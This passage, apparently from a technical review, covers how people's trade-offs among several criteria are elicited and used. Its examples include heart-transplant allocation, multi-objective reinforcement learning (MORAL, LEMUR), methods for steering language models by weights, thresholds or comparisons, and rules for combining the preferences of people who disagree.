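Half the participants also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which predicted the remaining answers. For these 13 people, the linear weights gave the correct prediction 82.3 percent of the time. The best language model reached 73.1 percent by itself and 79.2 percent with the linear prediction as an added input.

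With only 130 questions, 82.3 and 79.2 percent differ by four answers. The instructions also told the models to work out how much weight the person put on each criterion, although they mentioned that she might have a threshold. The test is therefore decent evidence that these models found little that the weights had missed, but weak evidence that people's preferences are linear. Asking some questions twice would help, because if people usually repeat the answers that the weights predicted wrongly, the linear model needs a different form.

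### From weights to a rule for assigning hearts

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and used the result as the goal for a new allocation rule. They first used a program to compute the best possible assignments for January to March 2019, including data on which hearts and patients arrived later. They then trained a neural network to imitate those assignments without the data on later arrivals. For each heart, the rule adds a learned correction to each patient's predicted gain in life years and picks the patient with the highest total.

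They tested the rule in a simulation of April to December 2019. The table compares it with current practice, a planner with perfect foresight, and a simple rule that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years.

| Criterion | Average weight | Current practice | Simple rule | New rule | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
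| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Value under the average weights | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
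| Ratio to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The last row gives what Zilberstein and colleagues call the competitive ratio, which is the value achieved divided by the value the planner achieved. The ratio was 0.95 for the new rule and 0.66 for current practice.

### What the ratio of 0.95 proves

The high ratio shows that the optimizer maximized the function well, but not that the function was the right goal, because the elicited weights define both the goal and the score. An equally good optimizer could have got an equally high ratio with made-up weights. The comparison also puts current practice at a disadvantage, since its designers weren't trying to maximize this function.

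The ratio also depends on where the scales start, even if nobody's preferences change. In the study, a score of zero corresponds to a gain of 5 life years per heart, 50 percent survival and similarly low values on the other criteria. If every scale started at an actual value of zero and the trade-off rates stayed the same, the ratios would be about 0.97 for the new rule and 0.84 for current practice. If only the survival scale changed, to start at 80 percent, they would be about 0.92 and 0.47.

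A better measure, which doesn't depend on the starting point, is the share of the gap between current practice and perfect foresight that each rule closes. The new rule closes about 84 percent of that gap, and the simple rule closes about 77 percent without using anyone's weights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving hearts to the patients with the largest predicted gain in life years. The weights add a smaller improvement, mainly for patients from disadvantaged communities.

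The results on the individual criteria are more convincing than the ratio. The new rule does better than current practice on five of the six criteria and worse only on distance, so most people would prefer it under a wide range of weights. This depends on the predictions being right. The life years gained are estimates from a statistical model, and choosing the highest estimates favors overestimates, as it does with reward models. The real gain is probably smaller than predicted.

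Under the average weights, one more life year per heart is worth about 3.9 percentage points of one-year survival. Participants saw a wide range of survival rates, such as 53.5 and 67.4 percent, but all the rules in the table produce about 87 percent. If people care more about survival when it is low, the learned trade-off may be wrong at that level. A simple check would be to show people the columns for current practice, the simple rule and the new rule, without labels, and ask which they prefer.

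### MORAL: learning the weights during training

An earlier method, *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), poses its questions while the system is still learning. Its agents act in simulated grid worlds, where they should follow social norms as well as complete a task. The program learns a separate reward for each norm from demonstrations, so nobody has to write the norms down as scores. It trains an agent to imitate the demonstrator and a classifier to distinguish the agent from the demonstrator, then derives the reward from the classifier.

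The remaining question is how to weigh these rewards against each other. The program keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights, w, and updates it after each comparison:

p(w | q₁, …, qₙ) ∝ p(w) × p(q₁ | w) × … × p(qₙ | w).

Here q₁ to qₙ are the answers so far, p(w) is the initial distribution and ∝ means "is proportional to". The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the weighted rewards, gives the probability of each answer. Weights that make the person's answers more likely become more probable.

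Suppose the program considers only two sets of weights for the assistant, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.43, 0.22, 0.35), and gives them equal probability. With scores measured in tens of points, the first set implies a 38 percent chance that she picks P5 over P2, and the second implies 53 percent. If she picks P5, the probability of the second set rises from 50 to 58 percent. The cutting method, apart from its small tolerance, would have discarded the first set. Updating probabilities is slower, but a careless answer does less harm.

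To choose a question, the program looks at pairs of runs, i and j, from the agent's current behavior and picks the pair with the highest value of

min(E[1 − p(i over j | w)], E[1 − p(j over i | w)]),

where E is the average over the current distribution of weights. This amounts to asking the question whose answer is closest to a coin toss. The rule works well when different weights predict different answers. But two almost identical runs also give a prediction of 50 percent under all weights, and comparing them teaches the program nothing. A better rule would check that the possible weights actually disagree.

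After each answer, the program trains the agent for a while on the rewards, weighted by their current average weights, and then asks again.

### What 25 simulated answers achieved

In one test, an agent had 75 steps to help six lost people and use a fire extinguisher. A hand-written reward covered the fire, and the program learned the reward for helping people from 50 demonstrations. A simulated person always preferred the run that saved more people, and compared time at the extinguisher only when two runs saved the same number.

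| Method | Comparisons | People saved, out of 6 | Steps spent on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| One reward learned from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The difference is large, but MORAL received the demonstrations and the fire reward, while the other method had to learn everything from comparisons. The result suggests that people need to answer few questions once a program has a reward for each criterion.

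Another test shows the limits of adjusting weights. The demonstrators disagreed about whether to help people or clean, but both avoided breaking vases. When Peschl and colleagues simulated a person who always preferred the run with more broken vases, the agent still learned to break fewer, because no mixture of the two rewards favored breaking them. This limit protects against a malicious user only if every learned reward is safe, and it also prevents an honest user from correcting an error that all the demonstrators share.

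The simulated person usually answered perfectly. When 10 percent of the answers were random, the results were much worse. The program can also get stuck, because its questions only cover what the agent currently does, and the person may never see a kind of behavior she would have preferred.

### What newer methods have added

In MORAL, the rewards for the norms stay fixed after the demonstrations. Since 2025, researchers have tried to learn the criteria from comparisons as well.

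In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) give a person the weights to use when comparing two options. For example, she might say which of two drives is better if speed counts for 70 percent and safety for 30 percent. Their method, Pb-MORL, learns a reward for each criterion from such answers and trains one policy that takes any weights as input. A user can later give safety more weight in bad weather without retraining the policy.

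This is convenient, but the method doesn't learn what anyone's weights should be. People would also find the questions hard to answer because they have trouble using abstract importance weights. Mu and colleagues had a program answer the questions, and their settings require 3,000 answers per round.

They also prove that comparisons on one criterion at a time are enough to identify the whole Pareto front, including unsupported solutions such as P6. That makes sense, because such comparisons show which policies dominate others. But the policy they train maximizes a weighted sum, and no weights would make P6 the best choice.

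In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learn one reward for each teacher instead of one for each criterion. Their program collects comparisons and trains several policies at the same time, each with a different balance between the teachers. Whenever a teacher's reward changes, the program recalculates the rewards for all stored behavior. When they reran MORAL on a simulated hopping robot, its results improved and then declined. They attribute the decline to MORAL's fixed rewards, which become unreliable as the robot behaves in ways that the demonstrations didn't cover.

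LEMUR did better than the other methods in most of Adikari and colleagues' tests, but the scoring favored it. For each teacher, they counted the best result from any policy in the set. Two teachers can both score well by choosing different policies, which doesn't help if they must share one robot. The main tests used programs as teachers, with up to 5,200 comparisons each. In a small human test, the researchers themselves answered 200 questions per teacher in under half an hour.

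In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask people, for each pair of runs, which one does better on each value and which one they prefer overall. The program uses the first kind of answer to learn what the values mean and the second to learn how much weight people give them. It then sorts people into groups with similar weights and trains a policy for each group. This separates disagreement about what a value means from disagreement about how much it matters. But the method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, and the paper tests it only on synthetic problems.

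| Method | Source of the criteria or rewards | How it gets the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zilberstein and colleagues | Measured outcomes | About 40 answers per person | One policy for the average weights |
| Peschl and colleagues | Demonstrations and a hand-written reward | 25 simulated answers | One policy |
| Mu and colleagues | Comparisons under stated weights | The user supplies them | One policy that accepts any weights |
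| Adikari and colleagues | Each teacher's comparisons | The program spreads them out | A set of policies to choose from |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Comparisons on each value | Overall comparisons | One policy per group |

### Asking first or asking during training

Asking first is easier to organize because people can finish in one session and don't have to wait for a system to train. Others can inspect the weights before anyone uses them, and developers can reuse them when circumstances change. Zilberstein and colleagues kept asking until they knew the weights to a chosen precision so that the weights could be reused. They could often have stopped sooner if they only needed to choose among the existing policies, as the Zionts-Wallenius session ended once P5 was chosen. But the answers collected by then might not be enough to rank an eighth policy.

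The main disadvantage of collecting all answers before training is that people can't object to what the optimizer does with them, such as exploiting a missing criterion, until training is over. Someone who answers questions during training can object earlier, and her answers concern behavior the system can actually produce. But she has to remain available, and what she sees depends on the training so far. If she changes her mind halfway through, earlier training may have optimized for a goal she no longer holds.

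A sensible compromise is to ask most of the questions first, train a policy, and then ask a few more about that policy and its close alternatives. In the heart study, the second-round questions could use survival rates near 87 percent. The company could show the decision maker its new assistant's replies next to replies from P5 and P6.

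## Steering language models with elicited trade-offs

A company that knows a user's trade-offs could train an assistant just for her, but training one for every user would cost too much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make one model, or a few, follow many trade-offs. Some methods take weights as input, and others take targets, thresholds or comparisons, so the company has to ask users questions that suit its method.

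Many of the experiments use HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 prompts with replies, and separate reward models that score replies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The usual baseline is Rewards-in-Context (RiC), an earlier method that puts the desired reward scores in the prompt.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

The most direct method is to give the model the weights in the prompt. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Multi-Objective Control, in which each prompt begins with a label and a number for each criterion, and the numbers add up to 1. These numbers could be swing weights. The decision maker who scored her three swings 100, 80 and 64 would get weights of 0.41 for helpfulness, 0.33 for autonomy and 0.26 for harm avoidance.

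A model doesn't know what such numbers mean until training teaches it. Write pᵢ for the weight on criterion i, Jᵢ for the usual reinforcement learning objective on that criterion, and Rᵢ for the model's average reward on it. Training maximizes

c₁ × (p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ + …) − c₂ × max(0, average of (Rᵢ − pᵢ)² − φ).

The first part is an ordinary weighted sum. The second is a penalty that applies when the average rewards differ from the weights by more than a tolerance φ. At each step, the program sets c₁ and c₂ so that the update improves both parts if possible. It uses an approximation that keeps the computing resources needed close to those of ordinary training, so He and colleagues could train a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card.

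The formula uses each weight twice, as an exchange rate in the first part and as a target level in the second. A person who says that helpfulness deserves half the weight hasn't asked for an average helpfulness reward of 0.5. The penalty also counts exceeding a target as an error, a fault it shares with goal programming. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a model with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.085 before the tolerance, while a model with 0.5 and 0.5 gets none, although the first is better on both criteria. The weighted sum is higher for the first model, so the overall result depends on the balance between the sum and the penalty.

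He and colleagues trained the model on 11 preset pairs of weights and scored its replies with reward models. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of solutions matches or beats, measured from a fixed poor point. The hypervolume was 14.2 for humor and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 for RiC, and 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.3. The order of the outcomes also matched the order of the weights perfectly. Separate models trained on plain weighted sums matched it perfectly too, although He and colleagues tested only five of them. The new method's advantage is therefore that one model replaces many and scores better. He and colleagues did not ask users whether they got the balance they wanted.

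### Offering a short menu of models

A person may not know how a model trained with her chosen weights will behave. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, but finds that a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 doesn't behave as she intended. The paper's method, PALM, produces a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every set of weights. She can choose a model from the portfolio after seeing how it behaves.

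In the example, P2 and P5 make a reasonable portfolio. Whatever the weights, the better of the two scores at least 82 percent as much as the best policy on the list. The ratio is lowest when all the weight is on harm avoidance, where P2 scores 70 and the best policy, P3, scores 85. Adding P1 and P3 to the portfolio raises the minimum to 89 percent.

PALM has to find such a set without training a model for every possible weighting.

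1. It lays out a grid of weights, with finer steps where a weight is close to zero.
2. It trains a model for one point on the grid, then checks which other points that model already serves well enough. The best attainable value at a weighting halfway between two others can't exceed the average of their best values, so the program can often tell without further training.
3. It trains a model for a point that isn't yet covered, and repeats the check until every point is.
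4. It removes models that the others make unnecessary.

With d criteria and tolerances μ (proportional) and α (absolute), the portfolio contains at most d × (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1) models. This bound is very loose. For three criteria, with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows about 232,000 models, but the largest portfolios in the experiments had three to six. In the test with the largest grid (14,911 points over four criteria), the program trained 11 or 12 models and kept 5.

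Evenly spaced weights can give users redundant options. When Kim and colleagues asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave almost the same reply as the one with all its weight on safety. The model with the weights PALM chose, about 0.70 and 0.30, gave a distinct third reply.

Kim and colleagues tested the portfolios on random weights, scored them with reward models, and used no human participants. A menu of five models would suit comparisons between whole policies, the kind of question that Whitfill and Slocum found informative but slow. Because the menu covers only people whose preferences are weighted sums, it would still omit P6.

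### Turning weights into a direction

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, argue that weighted sums are the wrong way to represent preferences. They turn the weights into a direction from the ideal point. Their compromise point, W, has the value

Wᵢ = minᵢ + ωᵢ × (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

on each criterion, where ωᵢ is the weight. The direction is the line from the ideal point through W. Along this line, the shortfall on each criterion, as a share of its range, is proportional to 1 − ωᵢ.

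With equal weights, the line from (90, 85, 85) passes closest to P6, which is 5.8 points away, compared with 9.1 for P5 and 10.6 for P2. A weighted sum with the same weights ranks P5 first, so the weights have different meanings in the two methods. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, helpfulness has twice the weight of each other criterion, but its shortfall on the line is two thirds of theirs rather than half. Trade-off rates are therefore the wrong input. It would be better to ask, "If you can't have the best of everything, how should we divide the shortfall?"

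P7 is 9.5 points from the line, closer than P2, although P2 is better on every criterion. The program therefore first sorts the replies in the dataset by dominance and keeps only the top fronts. It then trains a model on the 100 remaining replies closest to the line. To reduce overfitting, the program has first-stage models write replies to new prompts and trains on the 50 best-placed replies.

With 11 preset pairs of weights, the method's hypervolume was 0.75, compared with 0.63 for RiC, and it used 56 hours of graphics card time instead of 132. Only 7 percent of its replies collapsed, meaning that they repeated phrases or stopped after a few words, compared with 42 percent for RiC. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that most of this improvement came from training on a few good examples, although they blame linear weights for much of the collapse. When they used only the first stage of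 training, 6.7 percent of new replies collapsed if the 100 training replies were chosen by weighted sum, and 6.1 percent if they were chosen by direction. Training on the whole dataset gave 35.7 percent.

### Matching a target to a value function

In *UC-MOA* (2025), Cheng, Cai and colleagues avoid putting numerical values in the prompt, because language models can be poor at interpreting them. They train a library of value functions, small neural networks that never fall when a score rises and that differ as much as possible. They then label each training reply with the index of the function that ranks it highest relative to other replies. The language model learns to associate each index with a style of reply, so at run time the program only has to add the right index to the prompt.

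A user can give target levels, z, and the program picks the function gⱼ with the largest value of gⱼ(z). If the library contains both the average score and the lowest score, this rule would never favor the lowest-score function, even for someone who judges an assistant by its weakest area, because the average is never below the lowest score. Comparing percentile ranks, as the method does in training, would help.

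The method also accepts examples that the user has scored, and picks the function whose values are closest to her scores. If she gives 60 to replies typical of P2 and P5 and 66 to one typical of P6, the lowest-score function fits exactly. The average gives 68.3, 68.7 and 66.7, so it is off by more than 8 points on the first two. Asking her to score replies seems better than asking her for the target, and three scores are enough here because the library has already narrowed the possibilities.

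Cheng and colleagues tested UC-MOA with people as well as reward models. For each of five prompts, twelve volunteers compared a reply from UC-MOA with one from RiC and chose the one that was better on humor and helpfulness together. They preferred UC-MOA in 46 of 60 votes (77 percent). With only five prompts, a few unusually good replies could account for much of this. The volunteers also didn't state targets or score examples of their own, so the test provides little evidence about whether the program picks the right function for a person.

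### Thresholds that hold on average

A person who wants "the most helpful assistant that is safe enough" has given one criterion to maximize and a threshold for another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies such a preference while the model is writing, without retraining it. The method, SITAlign, solves a small problem before each token (a word or part of a word):

maximize E[Q₁] − β × D, subject to E[Q₂] ≥ t.

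Q₁ and Q₂ are the helpfulness and harmlessness that the finished reply is expected to have after a given next token, E is the average over the possible tokens, D measures departure from the original model's probabilities, and t is the threshold. The solution multiplies the original probability of each token by

exp((Q₁ + λQ₂)/β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number λ is a weight on harmlessness. It is zero if the reply already meets the threshold and rises as the threshold gets harder to meet. The threshold has therefore become a linear weight that the program works out for itself, so the user doesn't have to.

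This makes thresholds easier to state, but they apply only to averages. Suppose the company wants the most autonomy available with a harm avoidance of at least 75. Among single policies only P3 qualifies, and its autonomy is 50. A half-and-half mixture of P3 and P4 also averages 75 on harm avoidance, with an autonomy of 67.5, so the program would choose the mixture. Half the users would then get a policy that scores 65. (Here λ is 1.75, the weight at which P3 and P4 tie.)

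The experiments tested helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, helpfulness with a threshold on humor, and summary quality with a threshold on faithfulness. The researchers set the thresholds, and GPT-4 judged the replies. In the first test, SITAlign did 22.3 percent better on helpfulness than a method that combines the criteria with fixed weights. But the fixed-weight method did better on harmlessness, so the two methods balanced the criteria differently. A fairer test would adjust the fixed weights until both methods were equally harmless.

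The threshold came from an experiment in which GPT-4 judged over 90 percent of replies with a reward score of at least −12 to be harmless, on a scale from −36 to 0. A company could show a decision maker replies scoring near several possible thresholds and ask which is the lowest she would accept. Even if every reply met the −12 threshold, GPT-4 might still judge up to one in ten harmful.

### Are linear weights inadequate?

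He et al. and Gu et al. both object that a weighted sum cannot reach parts of the front that curve inward, such as the part containing P6. But a language model samples its words at random and answers many prompts, so it can act as the mixture of P2 and P5 that beats P6 on average.

If all mixtures are available, the possible averages form a convex set, so every Pareto optimal average is best under some linear weights, possibly tied with others. Linear weights can therefore be enough for someone who cares only about averages.

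Weights can still be awkward to steer with. At weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, P2 narrowly beats P5, but moving 0.01 from harm avoidance to autonomy reverses the order. The mixture of P2 and P5 does as well as the better of the two only when they tie exactly, and then every other mixture of them does equally well, so the weights don't determine which one the user gets. He and colleagues found something similar in a simple game in which a fisherman divides his time between fishing and gathering wood. Agents trained on weighted sums often spent almost all their time on one or the other. The usual penalty for departing from the starting model makes a language model's behavior change more gradually with the weights, which may be why separately trained models followed their weights so well in the earlier test.

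Gu and colleagues' evidence is about a different step, choosing training examples. When they picked individual replies by weighted sum, they got none from the inward-curving part of the front. This is a real limitation of weighted sums, but they had to build a special subset of HH-RLHF to show it, because the full dataset's front curves outward.

The objection is much stronger for someone who cares about each reply, because every reply from the mixture is still weak in some respect. UC-MOA applies its value functions to each reply before averaging, so they can represent a preference for replies without such a weakness. But it still maximizes an average, so many good replies can offset a few terrible ones. To guarantee that every reply meets the target or threshold, the program has to score each finished reply and discard any that fails, using a refusal or a safe standard reply as a fallback.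 Inaccurate scores can still let failing replies through.

### Learning from a few questions, or none

A user can also compare replies instead of setting weights or targets. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called UserAlign. A model writes 20 replies to one question, and the program converts each into a list of 64 numbers that represent its content. The program assumes that the user's taste is a weighted sum of these numbers. In each round, the user compares the reply that currently looks best with the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that still fit her answers. Her choice rules out the weights that contradict it, and the process stops when no other reply could be much better.

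Using a weighted sum does little harm here. With three criteria, a mixture of P2 and P5 can keep P6 from ranking first, whatever the weights. But when 20 replies are each described by 64 numbers, no reply is a mixture of the others, barring an exact coincidence, so each ranks first under some weights. The drawback is that the numbers have no names, so the user can't check or correct the weights.

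Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people online. Some played a character described to them, and others followed their own tastes. Each person later compared the program's choice with the model's standard reply. The table shows how often people following their own tastes preferred the program's choice.

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Questions chosen at random | Random reply, no questions |
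|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food advice | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

A few comparisons clearly help. Choosing them carefully may help further with food, but for images the differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 3 to 4 points on each figure. UserAlign learns fast because it treats every answer as free of mistakes, so one careless answer can rule out the right weights. The biggest drawback is that what it learns applies to only one question, and it starts again with the next. An average session took seven and a half minutes, which might be acceptable for designing a logo but not for deciding what to cook.

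At the other extreme, Preference Orchestrator asks the user nothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict suitable weights from the prompt. They started from replies that people had preferred in existing datasets, scored each on every criterion, and converted the scores rᵢ into weights:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(rⱼ/τ) over all criteria),

where τ controls how much the weights differ. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4o compares replies, a model trained with these weights won 47.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.4 percent for one trained with equal weights. On a harder test, Arena-Hard, the figures were 63.5 and 44.2 percent.

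Varying the weights by prompt is evidently useful, but the weights show which criteria a preferred reply scored well on, not what anyone would give up for them, so they aren't trade-off rates. A reply can be very polite because politeness required no sacrifice on other criteria. The weights also depend on the reward models' arbitrary zero points. With τ at 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but adding 2 to every score on the third criterion, which changes no preference, raises its weight to 0.42. The predicted weights could serve as a default until somebody asks the user about their trade-offs.

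### Choosing which criterion to ask about

If a company trains a model on several criteria, it needs labels for each, and the cost rises with the number of criteria. In OGC-DPO, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reduce the cost by choosing both the pair of replies and the criterion to ask about. The score of a possible question is

|q − pₖ| × novelty.

Here q is the probability that the current model prefers the first reply, and pₖ is the estimated probability that a judge of criterion k would prefer it. Novelty measures how much the resulting training update would differ from the updates that earlier labels on the same criterion produced.

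Suppose the model is evenly split between two replies, so q is 0.5. If the estimates are 0.55 for helpfulness, 0.8 for harm avoidance and 0.2 for autonomy, their gaps from q are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.3. The program would ask about harm avoidance or autonomy, not helpfulness. However, the rule gives a score of zero when q and pₖ are both 0.5, even though the program cannot predict the answer.

Vu and colleagues tested the method on three language models and three datasets with two, four and five criteria, using 1,800 labels each time. The method had the highest average reward in all nine combinations. With two criteria, the gain could be large, such as 10.7 compared with 9.4 for random questions. With four or five, it was often tiny, such as 80.0 compared with 79.8 for the best rival.

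The average reward fell in all nine combinations when Vu and colleagues removed pairs on which the criteria disagree from the training data. Some developers remove such pairs because they consider them harmful. The drop makes sense because the model's ranking of such a pair can't match both criteria, so the model can learn from at least one of the labels. The result also supports Drago and colleagues' view that conflicts are worth recording.

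Reward models supplied all the labels, and training combined the criteria with equal weights. The method therefore makes it easier to learn what each criterion means, but doesn't measure how much anyone values it. Vu and colleagues mention an earlier method, AMPLe, that also uses comparisons on several criteria, and infers a user's weights from them.

### Where the preferences came from

| Study | Question that could supply the input | Source of preferences in the tests |
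|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Swing weights | Preset weights, reward models |
| Kim and colleagues | Comparisons between whole models | Random weights, reward models |
| Gu and colleagues | How to divide the shortfall | Preset weights, reward models |
| Cheng and colleagues | Target levels or scored replies | Reward models, plus 60 votes from 12 people |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* | Lowest acceptable levels | Researchers' thresholds, reward models, GPT-4 as judge |
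| Pădurean and colleagues | Comparisons between replies | 960 people, plus simulated users |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Existing preference data, scored by reward models |
| Vu and colleagues | Comparisons on one criterion | Reward models |

Only two of these eight studies involved people. Neither had participants state what they wanted on each criterion, see the result and revise their request, so neither tests a full interactive method such as NIMBUS. Ceyhan's experiments used NIMBUS, but with a language model answering in place of a person.

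The parts for such a test already exist. Suppose a user reads replies from a model like P5 and asks for as much harm avoidance as possible, while letting helpfulness and autonomy fall to 65. This NIMBUS classification already has the form SITAlign requires, with one criterion to maximize and thresholds on the others. She could then read the new replies SITAlign produces and classify the criteria again.

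Each round would have to be fast enough that the user doesn't lose interest. SITAlign, Multi-Objective Control and UC-MOA can change the trade-off without retraining. Gu and colleagues' method needs about half an hour of GPU time for the first stage of training on a new direction. By their measurements, training a separate model on a weighted sum takes about 450 hours, so trying five trade-offs that way would take more than 2,000.

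## Combining the answers of people who disagree

Two people who disagree can both get what they want if each has their own assistant, but a hospital that runs one assistant for all its patients has to choose one policy. Nearly every procedure described so far takes its answers from a single decision maker. Pajasmaa, Miettinen and Silvennoinen (2024), in *Group Decision Making in Multiobjective Optimization*, report that the research literature also focuses on single decision makers. With a group, somebody also has to choose a rule for combining the answers.

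Suppose person 1 has the trade-off rates from the earlier examples, 1 for helpfulness, 0.5 for harm avoidance and 0.8 for autonomy. Person 2 cares mostly about harm avoidance and has rates of 0.3, 1 and 0.2. Dividing each person's rates by their sum gives weights of (0.43, 0.22, 0.35) and (0.20, 0.67, 0.13), and the policies then have these values:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
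| Person 1 | 67.0 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 67.6 | **69.9** | 66.9 |
| Person 2 | 52.0 | 69.7 | **75.3** | 65.7 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| Average, one of each | 59.5 | **69.2** | 68.6 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Average, nine like person 1 and one like person 2 | 65.5 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 67.4 | **69.3** | 66.8 |

### Averaging the weights

Zilberstein and colleagues combined the answers in the heart study by averaging people's weights, which gives the same result as averaging their values. With one person of each kind, averaging selects P2, which both rank second. With nine people like person 1 and one like person 2, it selects P5.

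*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies this kind of rule with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences follow the standard rules of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine how much each person should count or how to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

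The choice of scale can change which policy wins. If each person's weights add up to 1, P5 wins only when more than 82 percent of the group are like person 1. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, as in the heart study, the threshold is 79 percent. If each person's values run from 0 for her worst policy among P1 to P6 to 1 for her best, it is 61 percent. A group of ten in which seven are like person 1 would therefore get P2 on the first two scales and P5 on the third. Asking more questions about trade-offs can't settle which scale to use, because the answers show the rates at which a person would exchange one thing for another, not how much the outcome matters to her compared with how much it matters to others.

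An analyst can at least check whether the uncertainty could change which option is best. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) describes a simulation method for cases where nobody knows exactly what the members prefer or how much each should count. It estimates the share of possible weights for which each option is best. In the example, P2 is best whenever people like person 1 make up between 46 and 82 percent of the group, so a company that knows only that their share is between 50 and 75 percent can choose P2.

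### Protecting the worst-off person

The max-min rule is to choose the policy that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. Satisfaction here runs from 0 to 1 over P1 to P6, as on the third scale.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | **0.76** | 0 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

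P2 wins, and it would still win with nine people like person 1, because the rule does not depend on how many people are on each side. The rule would also make 999 people give up their favorite policy for the sake of one person.

The result also depends on which policies are on the list. If the company drops P3, person 1's least favorite policy becomes P6, and her satisfaction with P2 falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The lowest satisfaction anyone has is then 0.60 with P2 and 0.69 with P5, so P5 wins, even though P3 would not have won if it had stayed on the list. Fixing both ends of the scale in advance, for example by describing a barely acceptable policy to everyone, would prevent this.

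Some rules fall between averaging and max-min. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts people from least to most satisfied and gives the least satisfied the largest weights. Equal weights turn it into an average, and putting all the weight on the least satisfied person turns it into max-min. In the group of nine and one, P2 wins once the least satisfied person has more than 39 percent of the weight, compared with 10 percent under equal weights.

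A company can also promise everyone a minimum level of satisfaction. Suppose it can mix policies and guarantees person 2 an average satisfaction of at least 0.6. For the group of nine and one, the best mixture then uses P2 about a third of the time and P5 the rest of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a minimum always has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In this example, person 2 counts as about six people.

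They also compared these rules on real choices, including those of 2,387 people who had judged language model replies. Under plain averaging, some people ended up worse off than if the model had picked between replies at random. Floors prevented this by design but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. A company should therefore look at who those people are before it sets a floor, since they might be a minority with a serious complaint or labelers who clicked carelessly.

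### Negotiating a shared target

*A Method of Collective Decision Making Based on Multicriteria Optimization* (2014) describes a procedure in which members can respond to each other, whereas the methods above collect everyone's answers once and then calculate. Each member states how satisfied she wants to be, and the program combines these targets into one achievement function. It shows everyone the resulting solution, and they accept it or revise their targets. If both people in the example start with the same target, the first proposal is the max-min policy, P2.

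The group can also average its members' targets for each criterion. Suppose person 1 asks for P5's scores, (70, 60, 76), and person 2 asks for P3's, (60, 85, 50). The average is (65, 72.5, 63), which no policy meets, and the achievement function again selects P2.

Pajasmaa (2023), in *Group decision making in multiobjective optimization*, an earlier thesis version of the review, found 40 papers on group methods.

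| When members state preferences | Papers | Papers that select a final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 17 | 5 |
| After the search | 10 | 9 |
| During the search | 13 | 8 |

The interactive method NEMO-GROUP extends NEMO. Each member regularly compares two solutions, and the program uses all the answers to build value functions for the group. It finds a set of promising compromises but leaves the final choice to the group. In other methods, each member privately marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable results. The program then searches for results that satisfy as many members as possible and dissatisfy as few as possible. If it finds no compromise, a moderator leads another discussion.

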